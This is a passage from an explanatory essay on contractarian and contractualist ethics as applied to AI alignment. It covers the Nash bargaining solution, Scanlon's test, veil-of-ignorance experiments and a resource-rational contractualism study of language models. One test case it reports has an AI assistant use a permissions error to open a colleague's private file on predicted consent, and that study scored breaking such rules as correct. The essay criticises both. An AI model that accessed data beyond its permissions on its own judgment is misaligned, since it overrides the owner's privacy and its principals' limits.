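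The veil alone doesn't settle the matter. Harsanyi also imagined people who had an equal chance of being anyone, but he expected them to maximise average utility. If Ana's and Ben's utilities share a common scale, maximising their average gives x = 0.75.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if others could reasonably reject every principle that might be used to defend it. His test doesn't use a veil of ignorance. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes three limits on the reasons people may give for rejecting a principle. A reason must be personal, which means it is about how the principle affects somebody. It must be individual, so small complaints from many people don't add up to a large one. It must also be generic, so anyone in that situation would have it.

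These limits clearly settle the earlier case of five children, where curing one of a fatal illness means that each of the others loses a toy. The child who would die has a far stronger complaint than any child who loses a toy, so the sick child should be cured. Applying the test doesn't require adding up utilities or stipulating a fallback. The test is less precise for Ana and Ben. Ben can reject a principle that lets people profit from force, but the test doesn't determine how many hours he should get.

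| | Who takes part | What they know | Fallback | Ana's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes and Buchanan | Anyone strong enough to disturb the peace | Their own wishes and strength | Whatever conflict has produced | 71% |
| Gauthier | Anyone whose cooperation adds something | Their own wishes and abilities | What each would have without coercion | 41% |
| Rawls | Free and equal citizens | General facts, but not who they are | Gives nobody leverage, since nobody knows their own | 50%, unless inequality helps whoever has less |
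| Scanlon | Everyone owed a justification | Everyone's situation | None; the test compares complaints | No exact figure |

The first two shares come from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which neither Hobbes nor Buchanan proposed. Gauthier's terms are better for Ben than Rawls's because Ben owned a machine before the theft. A principal that grew rich without coercing anyone keeps its advantage under Gauthier's theory, so his limit on coercion falls well short of treating the parties as equals.

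### What AI researchers have taken from these theories

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, takes the contractualist side. In *A Matter of Principle*, he and Keeling object to defining alignment as following human intentions, or as being helpful, honest and harmless, because neither definition provides a justification for the people a system affects, who may hold very different beliefs about value. They propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Gabriel argues that where justice requires AI to meet egalitarian standards, it needs a public justification and must produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off.

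People can accept the same principle for different reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. One person may support a ban on torture because life is sacred and another because torture causes suffering. Unlike bargainers, neither has to give anything up. This kind of agreement helps most with broad prohibitions. Like the agreement that CEV looks for, it doesn't settle how Ana and Ben should divide the capacity.

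Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject aligning AI with everyone's combined preferences. They want each AI system to follow norms suited to its role and agreed by the people with a stake in it. Part of their case is the contractarian argument that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent AI has an incentive to do so, whereas parties with conflicting interests may each gain from shared norms.

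Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Following Scanlon, the developer might still give copyright holders a veto, because they could reasonably reject that policy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn against confusing a decision procedure with a standard of rightness. A designer could therefore use the Nash solution because it tends to produce acceptable policies, without believing that the formula makes them right.

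Developers already give models written principles. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* describes Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers against a written constitution and then learns from the results. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason over written policies before it answers. Neither method includes a step in which the people affected bargain. A developer could use such a document to instruct the model to act in ways many people would accept, but that instruction would not be evidence that those people had agreed to anything.

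MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises an article in which Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all lack political legitimacy when models answer questions on which reasonable people disagree morally. A bargain would meet their objection only if the people who disagree had taken part in it or accepted its terms.

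### Simulating a bargain, or following a rule

The 2025 paper on resource-rational contractualism, by Levine and colleagues, treats the Nash solution as the ideal and asks how an AI could approximate it cheaply. Getting everyone affected into a room is the most accurate method and the most expensive. The AI could instead simulate their negotiation, ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way, or apply a rule that earlier agreements have produced. It should choose the method m with the highest expected value of

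(the product of the parties' gains under m) − (the cost of using m).

This formula is flawed because the Nash product has no natural unit. If a rule yields an expected product of 0.30 with a penalty of 0.01, and a simulation yields 0.38 with a penalty of 0.12, the AI should follow the rule, which wins by 0.29 to 0.26. The Nash solution is supposed to stay the same when one person's numbers are rescaled. But doubling Ben's numbers doubles both products and neither penalty, so the simulation then wins by 0.64 to 0.59.

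Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. They wrote 130 cases to develop their prompts, then used 240 others about AI agents, half of them easy and half hard. In the easy cases, breaking a rule does a lot of harm for little benefit. In the hard ones, it does little harm and could benefit everyone involved. In one hard case from the first set, a stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace a flower in his absent neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one.

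| Prompt | Result | Text the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | Fairly accurate, less so on hard cases | Least |
| Find the relevant rule and apply it | Accurate on easy cases, poor on hard ones | Little |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect on both | Most |
| Choose between a rule and a simulation | High accuracy | In between |

Levine and colleagues chose the correct answers based on what would benefit everyone, and in every hard case the correct answer was to break the rule. In the negotiation prompt, they told the models to maximise mutual benefit and ignore prior ideas about rights. The results therefore show that models can reason this way when told to, but not that the conclusions are morally right.

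The flower case shows that a simulated bargain can justify an action by reference to a payment that nobody makes, because the scoring leaves out whether the payment happens. Hank's neighbour would probably agree to the swap in return for a share of the million. But Hank is free to spend the money however he likes, so the neighbour may lose the flower and get nothing.

In another hard case, a permissions error lets an AI assistant open a colleague's private file. The colleague can't be reached, and the file would help win a $1 million grant. The prompt tells the model to assume that its decision won't set a precedent. That is unrealistic for an AI that many people use, since people would learn that it opens private files whenever it predicts that the owner would consent. People might reasonably reject that general practice, which is the test a contractualist would apply.

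The paper's method is closer to contractarianism than its name suggests. Its contracts are deals between self-interested agents, each of whom does better than their best outside option. The method excludes deception, manipulation and coercion during the bargain, but an outside option can still reflect an old injustice such as Ana's theft.

### What people choose behind a veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested Rawls's predictions with 2,508 people recruited online. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three computer bots, and some positions had far better harvests than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should follow the principle of helping the most disadvantaged players or that of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who were already doing well. In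 one of the two conditions, participants didn't learn their position until they had chosen.

An odds ratio of 2 in the table means that the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were twice as high behind the veil.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) |
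| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

Participants then moved to a new random position and said whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had gained from helping the disadvantaged now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. This gap may arise partly because people who knew their position had often picked whatever helped them, so they had less reason to stay with it. Choices to maximise the harvest were less durable, with only 29% and 33% of the two groups keeping to them when it was against their interest.

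People's explanations suggest that the veil did more than make them cautious. In the first study, references to fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for 6.5%. Oddly, though, people also favoured disadvantaged bots. The null result in the fifth study suggests that the words "most disadvantaged" may partly explain people's choices, although a study of that size could miss a moderate effect.

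In an interview for PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers said they had tested only one kind of task and that results might vary between regions and cultures. Participants also couldn't choose a compromise, so the experiments don't compare the veil with a bargain.

### Agreements that nobody made

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. He imagined owning a painting without knowing its value. On Monday he would have sold it for $100, but nobody made an offer. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody has a right to buy it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. By the same reasoning, an AI can't hold Ben to a split merely because a model predicts he would have accepted it.

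Contractualists reply that they use the imagined agreement to find out which terms people have good reason to accept, not as a promise. Those reasons apply whether or not anybody signs. This seems right, but it gives up part of the appeal of agreement, because Ben can now dispute the reasons. When governments run a joint project, contractarians can point to real signatures, but those don't cover the citizens who opposed the deal or the countries outside it.

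Jürgen Habermas distinguished working out a justification alone from offering it to the people affected, who can answer back. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes simulated bargaining as a soft version of the second. It adds that language models still represent people too poorly on contested moral questions for the simulation to replace real discussion. An AI could still simulate objections to help draft a policy, and the people affected could then reject the draft.

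### Fairness that was there from the start

A second objection is that setting fair conditions for an agreement already requires answering the moral question. Ana's share in the earlier table ranges from 41% to 71%, depending on decisions about the fallback and what the parties know. If a designer leaves the stolen machine out of the fallback because theft is wrong, the agreement can't explain why theft is wrong.

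Gauthier wanted to derive morality from rational self-interest, but his limit on coercion looks like a moral premise to anyone who doubts his argument that coerced agreements won't last. Hobbes and Buchanan largely avoid this objection, but only by letting stronger parties get better terms.

Rawls could admit that his conditions are moral and still defend them as useful. People who disagree about an issue may agree that nobody should profit from force, and they can use the procedure to work out what follows from that belief. They can also revise the conditions if the results seem clearly unjust. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a teaching text on justice, accepts that the veil of ignorance by itself makes people ignore too much of the real world. It defends the device because our own concerns bias our thinking and we can learn from taking other points of view.

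That defence works among people who share its starting beliefs. It gives no reason to a government that denies outsiders are its equals. Such a government may sign only if the terms also serve its interests.

### Compromising with an abhorrent view

Two governments share an AI that handles applications for public housing. One wants it to treat all applicants alike. The other wants it to refuse everyone from an ethnic minority. If the AI refuses a fraction s of the minority's applications because of the applicants' ethnicity, the first government's utility is 1 − s and the second's is s. If the AI stays off unless the governments agree, then under the Nash bargaining solution it refuses half of the minority's applications on those grounds. The result is efficient, and both governments prefer it to no deal.

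Giving the minority a seat helps only a little. If its utility is also 1 − s, the Nash solution maximises s(1 − s)², and a third of the applications are still refused. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky and Gauthier's rule, half are refused. The formulas treat a wish to harm people as a preference like any other, and Gauthier's limit on coercion makes no difference because the fallback here doesn't come from anyone's use of force.

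Scanlon's test excludes the policy because an applicant refused a home over ethnicity has a far stronger personal complaint than a government official who dislikes living among the minority. The philosopher Avishai Margalit set a similar limit in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010). He thought people should accept many unjust compromises for the sake of peace, but never one that sets up or maintains a regime of cruelty and humiliation.

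Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make the same complaint about AI. They argue that a fair procedure among people with unacceptable values risks endorsing those values. They propose a floor that no group's preferences can override: an AI should be competent, factually accurate, honest and lawful. This floor would stop the AI from lying to applicants about why it refused them. It might not stop the refusals if the law required them, since Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem. To protect the minority, a floor would have to forbid the discrimination itself.

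Someone has to set any such floor, and people with abhorrent views usually think they are right. A designer can limit the risk of abuse by excluding a demand without excluding the party that makes it. The second government would keep its seat and could still bargain over health care, energy or computing time, but it couldn't trade concessions on these for refusals. It may then leave and build its own AI.

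The first government might sign a bad compromise because not signing would leave the minority even worse off, for instance under an AI that turned down every application. That can be a good reason to sign, but it doesn't make the terms just. A government that signs for this reason should insist on terms that later members can reopen, and should not let the AI enforce the refusals permanently.
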